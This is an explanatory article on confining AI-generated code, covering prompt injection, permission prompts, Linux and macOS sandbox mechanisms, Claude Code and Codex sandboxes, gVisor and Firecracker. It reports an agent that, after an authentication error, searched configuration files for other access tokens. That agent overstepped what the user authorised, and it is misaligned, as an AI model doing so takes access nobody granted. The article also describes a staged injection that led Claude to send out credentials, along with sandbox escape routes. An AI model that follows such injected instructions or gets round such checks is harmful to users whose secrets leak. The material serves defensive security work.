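# Sandboxing AI-Generated Code, and Whether Containment Should Depend on Secrecy

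## What is a sandbox, and why is AI-written code untrusted?

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact. Sandboxes predate AI coding tools. Krzyzanowski (2020), in *Application Sandboxing*, lists their traditional uses as running games from unknown developers or software from dubious sites, and letting security researchers watch suspected malware run. AI systems have added a new use because they write programs and run them, often within seconds and without anyone reading the code first.

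### Programs, kernels and privileges

A program is a set of instructions stored in a file, and a process is a running copy of it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls hardware, files, memory and the network. A process can calculate on its own, but to open a file or send data over a network, it must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Krzyzanowski notes that a program needs system calls for anything beyond computation, whether or not it has been compromised. This makes system calls a natural place to control what a program does, and operating systems offer several ways to do so.

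The host is the machine and operating system that a sandbox runs on. A privilege is permission to do a particular thing, such as reading a folder or changing system settings. A process normally inherits the privileges of whoever started it, so a calculator app could in principle open its user's tax returns.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software should have prevented, and an exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before the software's maintainers know about it, so no fix exists yet. An escape occurs when a confined program gains access that its sandbox should have denied.

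Suppose a user has a file of sales figures and asks a coding agent for the monthly averages. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, execute it and act on the result. The agent writes and runs a short script, `analyse.py`, which opens the sales file and computes the averages correctly. The script also contains a few lines that read the user's SSH key and upload it to a server on the internet. An SSH key is a secret file that lets anyone who has it log in to other machines as the user.

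On a laptop with no sandbox, nothing stops this, because the script runs under the user's account, which is allowed to read the key. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the chipmaker's team of in-house attackers, warns that coding agents run command-line tools with the user's permissions. It lists the folder that holds SSH keys among the major targets for theft.

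### Where the extra lines come from

Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Its engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the possible causes into three groups: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

User misuse covers carelessness as well as malice. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in a staged internal attack, emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of its steps told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repeats of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The case falls between two groups, since the user was careless but an attacker supplied the prompt. The model's defences didn't help because they are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had entered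 the request.

Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error during a task and, instead of asking, searched configuration files for other access tokens it might use. The agent was trying to finish the job and had no hostile intent, but it overstepped what the user had authorised. In Anthropic's experience, better models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

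External attackers can attack the software around the model by conventional means, or they can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads so that the system follows them. Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request, the files it opens, the web pages it fetches and the output of its tools as one body of text, with no reliable separation between instructions and data. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the user's machine. A sentence planted in a project's README (its introductory text file), or in one cell of the sales file in the running example, may be enough. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular general-purpose agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in a single context.

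Anthropic reports that prompt injection succeeds against Claude Opus 4.7 roughly 0.1% of the time for a single attempt on one benchmark, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker has 100 attempts and adapts between them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a newer, commissioned test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three later Claude models with an automated reviewer switched on. The testers had tuned those attacks against Opus 4.7, though, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who tunes against the model actually in use. The consequences of a successful injection depend heavily on what else the agent can do. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a Linux sandbox for agents, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that, like the one with the sales file, combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the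 outside.

Any of the three causes could produce the same `analyse.py`, and reading the script wouldn't reveal which one did. This is the practical reason for treating all AI-written code as untrusted. "Untrusted" means that the safety of the machine shouldn't depend on the code behaving well, even though nearly all of it is fine. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) treats the model, any instructions injected into it and the code it produces as untrusted, and the host, its kernel and the isolation software as trusted. Some components have to be trusted, and a flaw in them defeats the other protections.

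### Supervising actions or limiting reach

One response is to have a person or another program decide whether to allow each action. Claude Code began this way. It could read files freely but had to ask permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's usage data then showed that users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and the newer figure, from August 2026, is 97%.

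Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic itself says, so that number doesn't prove that nobody reads them. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests, and a user who approved only 93% would be refusing far too many. To judge whether supervision works, we need to know how many of the dangerous requests people approve.

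A later experiment measured that directly. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93%, but the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so a developer guarding a personal laptop might do better. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automated replacement for human review. The drop over a session is harder to explain by the artificial setting, and it fits what security researchers have long found about repeated warnings.

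Approving without reading is not always negligence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems.

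Attention alone wouldn't fix the problem, because the prompts often leave out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effects. One example is a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, the user with the sales file would see a request to run `analyse.py` and could read it carefully without learning anything about the SSH key.

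An automated reviewer doesn't get tired. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's classifier, a model that evaluates each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But it can still make mistakes. Anthropic reported that an earlier version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

The other response is containment, which limits the harm a program can do by restricting what it can reach, rather than by judging each action. Inside a suitable sandbox, `analyse.py` can find the sales file but no SSH key. If the key were there by mistake, the upload would still fail, because the sandbox blocks connections to that server. These limits apply whether a user, a model or an attacker added the extra lines, and nobody has to decide whether the script is malicious. An approval prompt gives no such guarantee. According to Anthropic's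 documentation for Claude Code, an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can unless the user also turns on the sandbox.

Containment can also reduce the burden of supervision. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, since an agent that stays within fixed limits needs to ask for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that this only works if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for Apple computers, says that most users of coding agents don't run a sandbox, though it calls its evidence anecdotal.

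A sandbox also doesn't prevent harm within its limits. If the script needs write access to the folder with the sales figures, it can ruin them. It can also report the wrong averages. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions. Containment limits the damage, but the work itself still needs checking.

### Design rules from the 1970s

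The rules for building such limits come from the era of shared mainframes. The classic statement is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Its glossary covers the problem of the sales file under "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Four of the paper's eight design principles matter most in a sandbox.

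- **Least privilege.** Every program should run with the smallest set of privileges that its job requires. `analyse.py` has to read one file and return some numbers. It has no need for the rest of the home directory or for the internet.
- **Refusal by default.** The designer lists what a program may do, and the system refuses everything else. (Saltzer and Schroeder call this "fail-safe defaults".) The argument is about how mistakes come to light. If a list of permissions omits something legitimate, the program breaks and somebody complains. If a list of prohibitions omits something dangerous, the program works and nobody notices. A rule that blocks the SSH folder, for instance, does nothing for the cloud credentials stored next to it.
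- **Complete mediation.** The system checks every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Coding agents offer a modern version of that shortcut: by Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Checks inside the agent's own software have a further gap, as NVIDIA explains, because once an approved command starts another process, that software no longer controls what happens.
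- **Economy of mechanism.** The protective part should be as small and simple as possible. Ordinary use doesn't reveal a flaw that opens an unwanted path, since ordinary users don't go looking for one. Finding it takes line-by-line inspection, which is only feasible for something small.

Three more principles matter in narrower ways. Separation of privilege requires two independent keys for a sensitive act. Least common mechanism means minimising what different users share, because anything shared is a possible path between them. Psychological acceptability requires protection that people can routinely apply correctly, and a system that prompts the user fifty times in a session arguably doesn't meet that requirement. The eighth principle, open design, is that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight as warnings, not absolute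 rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review.

Three years earlier, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had set out the requirements for the enforcing part of a system. He was writing for the US Air Force with a panel of experts. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but they did not address the threat that worried the panel, which was an authorised user who could write and run any program and meant to misuse that ability. An AI agent with a shell is in much the same position, whether or not it intends any misuse.

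The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list can be laid out as a table, with programs and users down the side and the things they might use along the top. In the row for `analyse.py`, the entry under the sales file is "read" and the entry under the SSH key is blank. Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, or a hostile program will alter it. The system must always invoke it, because any code that can skip the check must itself be trusted. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they can't know that it meets the first two requirements.

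He showed how a real system could fail, using a Honeywell mainframe of the time as his example. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

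Anderson didn't think hired attackers could make up for this. A team that breaks in has found one flaw, but there may be others, and if the team fails, the system's security is still unknown. As of 1972, every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded.

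## How does an operating system confine a program?

Modern operating systems put Anderson's reference monitor in the kernel. For each process, the kernel records which user it belongs to, what special privileges it has, which files and network are visible to it, and which extra rules apply to it. The kernel checks this record when the process makes a system call. A confined program can't edit the record because only the kernel can write to the memory that holds it. A new process starts with its parent's limits, so restrictions on a shell also apply to any script the shell starts and anything that script starts.

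Linux gained its controls one at a time over several decades, for different purposes, so a Linux sandbox combines separate controls. The kernel enforces all of them, but several would do nothing on their own to protect the SSH key in the running example.

### User accounts and capabilities

The oldest control is the user account. Every process runs as some user, and every file has an owner and a short list of who may read, write or execute it. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks whether these permissions allow that user access. SSH keys are normally readable only by their owner. This stops other users of the machine from reading them, but it doesn't stop `analyse.py`, which runs as the owner.

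A separate account for the agent would fix this, and Android phones do something similar by giving each app its own user number. On a laptop it's awkward, because someone with administrator rights has to create the account and set up both accounts to share the project folder. An ordinary process can't switch accounts by itself, but it can start certain installed programs, such as `sudo`, that run with the administrator's powers no matter who starts them. Linux sandboxes usually prevent this with a flag called `no_new_privs`, which a process can set on itself but can't clear.

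The administrator account on Linux, root, bypasses most file checks. Capabilities split root's power into about forty separate permissions, such as changing network settings or reading any file regardless of its owner. A service that needs one of these can keep it and permanently give up the rest. This is especially important for containers, whose programs often run as root. An ordinary user's script normally has no capabilities, so removing them does not protect the SSH key. Some capabilities are also much broader than others. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many unrelated operations that a process holding it on the host is close to being root.

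### Namespaces and control groups

A namespace changes what a process can see. A process in its own mount namespace has its own tree of files, and whoever builds the sandbox decides what goes into it. If the builder includes the system libraries and the project folder but leaves out the home directory, the script has no path to the SSH key. A process namespace hides the other programs on the machine, and a new network namespace starts with no connection to the outside.

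A process can't normally return to the host's view by itself. But a namespace mainly controls what a process can look up, so if the program that set up the sandbox left a host folder open, the confined process may still be able to use it.

Creating most kinds of namespace takes administrator rights. User namespaces get around this by letting an ordinary user act as root inside the namespace while remaining an ordinary user outside it. Bubblewrap, a small open-source tool that several coding agents use on Linux, can build a sandbox this way. But user namespaces also let ordinary programs reach parts of the kernel that previously only root could reach, and exploit any flaws there. Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces since version 24.04 for this reason.

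Anthropic tells users of its coding agent to exempt only bubblewrap from that restriction. *Sandbox*, a documentation page for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, offers a command that lifts the restriction for the whole machine. A user who runs it to confine one agent also removes a protection against every other program.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use and how many processes it can start. If `analyse.py` went into an endless loop or kept starting copies of itself, a cgroup would stop it from using up the laptop's resources. The script can't raise its own limits unless someone has given it write access to the group's settings. Cgroups don't stop the script from stealing a key, because that takes almost no memory or processor time.

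### Seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt

Seccomp lets a process install a filter, a tiny program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call. The filter checks the call and its arguments. It can allow the call, make it fail, kill the process, or pass the decision to a supervisor, which is a separate process outside the sandbox. A process can add stricter filters later but can't remove any, and its children inherit them all. Filters are mainly used to block access to parts of the kernel that a program doesn't need. For example, a script that averages sales figures doesn't need to mount a disk or load a driver.

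The filter receives arguments only as raw numbers, though. When a program opens a file, the argument is the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there. It can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it can't distinguish the sales file from the SSH key. A supervisor can look up the name, but another thread of the program might change it after the supervisor checks it and before the kernel uses it. This time-of-check-to-time-of-use race makes naive supervisors unsafe.

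Landlock fills this gap. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and what it may do in each, then tells the kernel to enforce it. From then on, the kernel refuses any other access of the kinds the list covers. The process needs no administrator rights, and it can tighten the rules later but never loosen them. The kernel applies the rules to the file it has found, so a program can't get around them by changing the name partway through the request.

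Landlock at first restricted only access to files. Newer versions can also restrict TCP ports (the numbered endpoints for most internet connections) and some communication between processes. *Sandlock* requires Linux 6.12 or later to get all of these controls. Landlock does not cover UDP, the protocol behind most name lookups, so a sandbox needs something else to control it. Landlock also doesn't hide files, so a script that can't read the SSH key can still find out that the key exists.

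On Apple computers, the main mechanism for confining a program is Seatbelt. It takes a profile, a text that specifies which operations on files, the network and system services the program may perform. The macOS kernel applies the profile to the program and all its descendant processes, and the program can't remove it once running.

A profile's protection depends partly on which other programs the confined program can talk to. Mac applications can send each other requests called Apple Events, and a script that can send them may be able to get an unconfined application to act for it. Claude Code's profile blocks Apple Events by default, and Anthropic warns that the setting that allows them also lets confined commands launch other applications outside the sandbox. On Linux, a program that can talk to the background service of Docker, the popular container software, effectively has access to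 the host, because the service will start containers with whatever access the program requests.

### Following the attempt on the SSH key

Suppose the user runs `analyse.py` on Linux in a sandbox with a seccomp filter and Landlock rules. The rules allow reading the project folder and the system's own libraries, and nothing else. The script reaches the line that opens the SSH key.

1. Python turns the request into a system call, `openat`, and the processor switches from running the script to running the kernel.
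2. The seccomp filter allows the call, because the script also needs `openat` for the sales file.
3. The kernel looks up the name in the script's mount namespace. In this sandbox the script sees the same file tree as the user, so the kernel finds the key.
4. The kernel compares the key's owner with the user running the script. They are the same, so this check passes too.
5. Landlock looks for a rule that allows reading the key or a folder above it. There isn't one, so the call fails with "permission denied", and the script never receives any of the key.

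Landlock stops the theft here. If the sandbox had used a mount namespace without the home directory, the call would have failed at step 3 with "no such file". On a Mac, a Seatbelt profile that forbids reading the key would have produced a refusal much like the one in step 5.

If the sandbox instead allows the read, the script gets the key but must make further system calls to send it to an outside server. In a network namespace with no outside connection, those calls fail because the kernel has no route to the server.

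### Containers and the shared kernel

A container combines most of these controls. The Linux kernel has no single container feature, so a program called a container runtime sets up the parts from a configuration. It creates the namespaces, attaches a prepared file tree, puts the process in a cgroup, removes most of root's capabilities, installs a seccomp filter and finally starts the program. A container for the running example would hold Python, its libraries and the sales file. The program could not read the SSH key unless someone had also attached the home directory.

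Mistakes in setting up a program's confinement can let it escape. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a 2024 flaw in runc, a runtime that many agent sandboxes use. Like the forgotten open folder described above, runc left a reference to a folder on the host open, and a specially built container could use it to reach the host's files. The flaw was in runc rather than the kernel, and runc's maintainers have since released a fix.

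A flaw in the kernel is worse because a single exploit may defeat every control. Every container on a machine makes its system calls to the host's kernel. That kernel stores each process's user ID, capabilities, namespaces, seccomp filter and Landlock rules in its own memory and enforces them. If a flaw lets a program write to that memory, the program may be able to make itself root, switch to the host's view of the files and remove the remaining restrictions.

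So the controls back each other up against only some failures. If someone forgets a Landlock rule, a mount namespace may still hide the key, but a serious kernel flaw can make both controls fail together.

Nobody can realistically rule out such flaws by inspection. Anderson already thought a mainframe's operating system was too large to verify, and the Linux source code now runs to tens of millions of lines, although any one machine uses only a fraction of them. Seccomp helps because a program can't trigger a flaw in code it can't reach. But even a strict filter has to allow the calls a useful program needs, and those calls reach a lot of kernel code. A stronger defense puts a second kernel between the program and the host, as gVisor and microVMs do.

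### Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. On Linux, each confined command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection of its own, so it can reach the network only through a proxy that checks the destination. The sandbox is off by default, and users turn it on by typing `/sandbox`.

Once the sandbox is on, a command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can't contact a server until the user, a setting or, in the mode with an automated reviewer, the reviewer allows it. Both limits follow the rule of refusal by default. But a command can read nearly the whole computer by default. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says this includes the SSH folder and tells users to block it themselves.

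`analyse.py` could therefore read the key in a default Claude Code sandbox, and only the network rules would stop the upload. When Anthropic announced the sandbox in October 2025, it said that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal a user's SSH keys. That is true only if the script can't reach a server that will accept the key. A stronger set-up would also block the read, so one badly chosen network permission couldn't expose the key. Anthropic has since added a setting that blocks access to the home directory and other places that hold user files, apart from the working folders and some exceptions.

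The project folder also needs some protection. It can contain settings for Claude Code and scripts that Git, the version-control tool, runs automatically. If a confined command could change these files, an unconfined program might later use the altered versions. Claude Code therefore blocks writes to a list of such files, even inside folders that are otherwise writable.

Anthropic gave no sample size or comparison method for the 84% drop in permission prompts. The figure measures convenience and provides little evidence of how well the sandbox resists attack. Claude Code has two sandbox modes with the same limits on files and network access. One approves most confined commands automatically, and the other keeps the usual prompts. The drop therefore comes from no longer asking users about commands that the sandbox confines, and how safe that is depends on how well the sandbox confines them.

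Commands can also run outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, this can happen in several ways:

- If a required component is missing, or the computer runs Windows without its Linux subsystem, Claude Code runs commands with no sandbox, unless the user has set it to refuse to start.
- If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the mode, the user or an automated reviewer decides, or the command runs with no check at all. An existing rule that approves the command also approves the repeat.
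- Users can list commands that always run outside. If the list includes a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it unconfined.
- Commands that users type into Claude Code themselves usually run outside as well.

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and add-on tool servers on the same machine run with the user's full access.

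These exceptions exist because real work needs tools, such as Docker, that don't work inside the sandbox. But they weaken the requirement that every access go through the monitor. Anthropic acknowledges that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get something past it. Users can turn off the repeat attempts, and administrators can require the sandbox. To confine the built-in tools and add-ons too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

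### Codex and CodeBuddy Code

Codex turns on its sandbox in its default mode. As OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains, commands have no network access by default and can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. Codex also makes its own settings and Git's internal folder read-only.

According to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. It switched to bubblewrap in March 2026 and kept the old Landlock version as an option, according to the README and change note in *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026). Codex still uses seccomp alongside bubblewrap. On macOS it uses Seatbelt. OpenAI found no comparable ready-made tool on Windows, so it built its own sandbox.

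These defaults restrict writing more tightly than reading, as Claude Code's do. Newer permission profiles, still in beta, can also restrict reading. One sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets commands read only the project and the system files that common tools need. Users can instead keep broad read access and block specific locations, such as the SSH folder. The first approach is safer because it blocks any reading that the profile doesn't allow.

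A Codex command can run outside the sandbox if the user approves it or has delegated approval to an automated reviewer. Users can also write rules that let particular commands run outside it. A full-access setting removes the sandbox, and one command-line option removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI allows only two modes in its internal use of Codex: read-only and writing within the workspace.

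When an agent runs inside a container, the container's restrictions may stop bubblewrap from creating its own namespaces. In that case, OpenAI suggests switching off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container instead. A malicious project can then steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials, so OpenAI recommends this only for trusted projects. Claude Code has a setting that weakens its sandbox so that it can start inside a container, and Anthropic advises using this setting only when the container provides enough isolation.

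CodeBuddy Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, also uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Users turn on the sandbox with `/sandbox`, as in Claude Code. By default, it allows access to the current folder and blocks sensitive system locations. Tencent cautions that the sandbox may not be running even on a supported operating system, because that also depends on the settings and on whether the required components are present.

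### Sandlock's fixed rules and supervisor

*Sandlock* (May 2026) confines programs on Linux without administrator rights, a container image or new namespaces. Its central idea is to separate the rules someone can write before a program starts from the decisions that depend on what the program does.

Sandlock puts fixed rules, like "this script may read the project folder", into Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them without outside help. A supervisor makes other decisions, such as whether a connection leads to an approved server when the server's address is known only once the program tries to connect. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

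The supervisor has to avoid the timing problem described earlier. For a network connection, it copies the destination address once, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection itself, so changing the original has no effect. Before inspecting a new program's arguments, it freezes every process that could alter them. The developers still don't rely on a program's name to block anything, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version.

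Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions. In the running example, one stage could read the sales file and compute the averages with no network access. A second stage could send the averages to a website without being able to open the sales file. No single stage would then combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication. However, the first stage could still hide private data in the results it passes on, and the second stage would send that data out. The person who designs the stages also has to divide the task sensibly.

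Sandlock's developers timed `echo`, a command that prints text, on a workstation with a six-core AMD processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18, and took the median of 20 runs. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds. Starting the same command in Docker took about 44 times as long as with Sandlock. They used Docker's ordinary administrator-run version, which they considered the more favourable one for Docker.

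An agent might run dozens of short commands in a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds for each would be noticeable. But an agent can keep one container open and run many commands in it, which avoids most of the delay. Bubblewrap would be a more useful comparison than Docker, since Claude Code and Codex already use it. The paper's feature table lists about 30 milliseconds for Bubblewrap and a similar tool, but the charted benchmarks cover only Docker and an unconfined program.

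In a database test, the speed of a program confined by Sandlock was within the normal variation of an unconfined program's. The supervisor slows programs when it has to handle their network messages. A short exchange between two confined processes took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a delay that hardly matters next to a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

The security test was much smaller, with only ten checks, such as whether Sandlock blocked a read outside the permitted folders and allowed one inside them. All ten gave the expected result, which shows that the rules work as configured in ordinary cases. Nobody tried to break out, so the test gives little evidence about a determined attacker. Sandlock also counts memory and processes through its supervisor instead of using cgroups, which by the paper's own account are stronger against a program that tries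 to exhaust the machine's resources.

The lead author, Cong Wang, works for Multikernel Technologies, which hosts Sandlock in its public code repository. The company therefore has a commercial interest in a favourable comparison with Docker, although anyone can inspect the code and repeat the measurements. The paper states that Sandlock does not defend against flaws in the shared kernel, and recommends a microVM for running hostile code from several customers on one machine.

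## What do separate kernels and language runtimes add?

One serious flaw in the host's kernel can defeat any of the sandboxes described so far. gVisor and virtual machines put a second kernel between the program and the host. WebAssembly and JavaScript isolates instead run the program without system calls, so it can use only the functions the surrounding software provides.

Filtering system calls offers only limited protection, because useful programs need so many of them. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) at Amazon Web Services (AWS) report that a trivial Linux program needs 15, and they cite a study in which a typical 2015 Ubuntu installation needed 224. AWS servers run programs from many customers side by side. Each call that AWS blocked could break some customer's program, and each call it allowed exposed more of the kernel.

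### gVisor

Google's gVisor is an open-source user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles a confined program's system calls in place of the host's kernel. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux, including the file systems, memory management and network code. The developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. Such errors are the largest class of security flaws in kernels written in C, such as Linux.

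When `analyse.py` makes a system call, a seccomp filter stops the call and gVisor passes it to the Sentry. Seccomp normally decides whether a call may go ahead, but here it stops every call the script makes. The Sentry works out the result itself, returns it to the script, and lets the script continue. This avoids the timing race that affects naive supervisors, because the host's kernel never goes back to read the script's request.

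This way of intercepting calls is named Systrap. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) introduced it as a fast alternative to an older method, and it is now the default. gVisor can also use KVM, the part of Linux that controls the processor's virtualisation features.

The Sentry handles some calls without involving the host. If the script requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a list it keeps for the sandbox. For other calls, the Sentry uses the host's kernel. When the script waits for data from another process in the sandbox, for example, the Sentry may have the host's kernel pause it until the data arrives. But the Sentry composes that request itself and, according to gVisor's introduction to its security, never forwards a call from the program. Because of this, a Linux feature that the developers haven't reimplemented doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

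gVisor's *Security Model* lists what the Sentry may do on the host. It can exchange messages with a companion process called the Gofer, which manages files. It can send and receive packets through a virtual network device. And it can make a small set of host system calls, for things like timers and synchronisation. A seccomp filter and namespaces confine the Sentry to this list. *Gvisor inside* (2018), a set of technical notes, includes a slightly later log, from January 2019, in which the filter permitted 55 host calls and excluded the ones that open files or network connections.

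The rule on opening files has since loosened. Edera, a company that sells a competing product, points out that current versions use directfs mode by default. The Gofer opens some folders and passes them to the Sentry, which then opens files inside them directly. This is faster, but a compromised Sentry can now make a kind of host call that the 2019 filter would have refused.

gVisor's developers say that an attacker has to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel to get out, and that the two share no code. That is a good argument for flaws in system calls, which gVisor describes as the most common kind. It doesn't cover every kernel flaw, because the script's instructions still run directly on the processor. gVisor's own documentation mentions a flaw that an attacker could trigger just by running certain instructions, with no particular system call. It affected Xen, a widely used hypervisor,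 as well. gVisor also provides little defence against side channels such as Spectre, in which a program infers secret data from its effects on the processor's timing.

### Which programs gVisor slows down

Calculations run at full speed in gVisor because they don't go through the Sentry. System calls are slower. gVisor (2021) published timings from the Chinese payments company Ant for a system call that does almost nothing, measured on an Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2 processor. The call took 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux, 830 in gVisor's KVM mode and 6,249 with the method that Systrap has since replaced.

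Comparing 62 with 830 nanoseconds overstates gVisor's slowdown. With Linux's protection against a well-known processor flaw turned on, the ordinary call took 236 nanoseconds, so gVisor was about 3.5 times slower rather than 13. The fixed overhead is also a smaller share of the total time when a call does real work.

File access usually slows down the most, followed by networking, according to gVisor's tuning guide. Google Cloud's examples are Python programs that import many libraries and builds of large programs from source. Both are routine for a coding agent. `analyse.py` might take longer to open the hundreds of small files in a data-analysis library than to analyse the sales figures.

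Published benchmarks are a poor guide to how large the effect is. gVisor's *Performance Guide* mostly tests the older interception method, which had by far the highest overhead. *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, a user's 2026 message to a gVisor discussion group, reports that gVisor was five to six times faster than a plain container on a test of random disk reads and writes. Turning off two of gVisor's file optimisations made little difference. A sandbox can't make a disk faster, so the test was probably measuring something else, such as access to data held in memory.

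A reimplementation of Linux can also get Linux's behaviour wrong. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) checked for this at Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. They ran 74,379 programming tasks in both plain containers and gVisor. The result was correct in 86.78% of cases in plain containers, compared with 85.18% in gVisor at first and 86.91% after engineers fixed the problems they found. One such problem made a common terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core while idle.

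gVisor's tiny lead at the end doesn't mean that it is now better than Linux at being Linux. Some of the tests pass or fail at random, and the total combines differences in both directions. On a set of 89 terminal tasks, plain containers passed everything and gVisor still failed two. On a much larger set, gVisor came out ahead by about 90 tasks, which the article doesn't explain. Still, the comparison is large and uses real projects, and it makes a strong case that most code an agent writes will work in gVisor. It didn't measure speed.

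### Virtual machines and Firecracker

A virtual machine (VM) gives the confined program its own complete kernel, the guest kernel. The guest runs directly on the processor, in memory that the hardware keeps separate from the host's. When the guest does something that needs the host, such as using a disk, the processor suspends it and transfers control to software called a hypervisor. On Linux, the hypervisor's work is split between KVM, which is part of the host's kernel and manages the processor's virtualisation features, and a virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program that imitates the hardware a kernel is written to use.

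Most of the danger comes from that imitation. An emulated disk or network card is code on the host that accepts input from the guest, so every device adds to the attack surface. LWN, a Linux news site, points to past flaws in the device code of QEMU, a general-purpose monitor. QEMU can imitate many kinds of hardware, and by 2020 it had more than 1.4 million lines of code.

AWS wrote Firecracker to replace QEMU for customers' short-running programs, and released it as open source in December 2018. These programs don't need USB, sound, video or the start-up firmware of a real computer, so Firecracker doesn't provide them. AWS lists its devices as a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard, which the guest uses to reset itself. The 2020 paper also lists a serial console for text. A VM this minimal is called a microVM. Firecracker was about 50,000 lines of Rust, another language that prevents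 most memory errors, and it could not start Microsoft Windows without significant changes.

The line counts leave out the part of the host's kernel that Firecracker depends on. KVM alone had about 120,000 lines, and Firecracker also uses Linux's own code for disks, scheduling and memory. Agache and colleagues accept that this adds to the code they have to trust. They cite a study that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and argue, from experience at AWS rather than measurement, that a monitor mostly uses that code.

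A separate guest kernel removes the trade-off between security and compatibility. AWS can let a customer's program use every feature of the guest kernel because AWS already treats that kernel as hostile. A program that becomes root inside the guest still has to get past the monitor or KVM.

Kata Containers brings the same protection to container users. It starts each pod, a group of one or more containers in Kubernetes, in a lightweight VM with its own kernel (Podala Narasimha, 2026, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*). Kubernetes is the standard software for managing containers across many machines.

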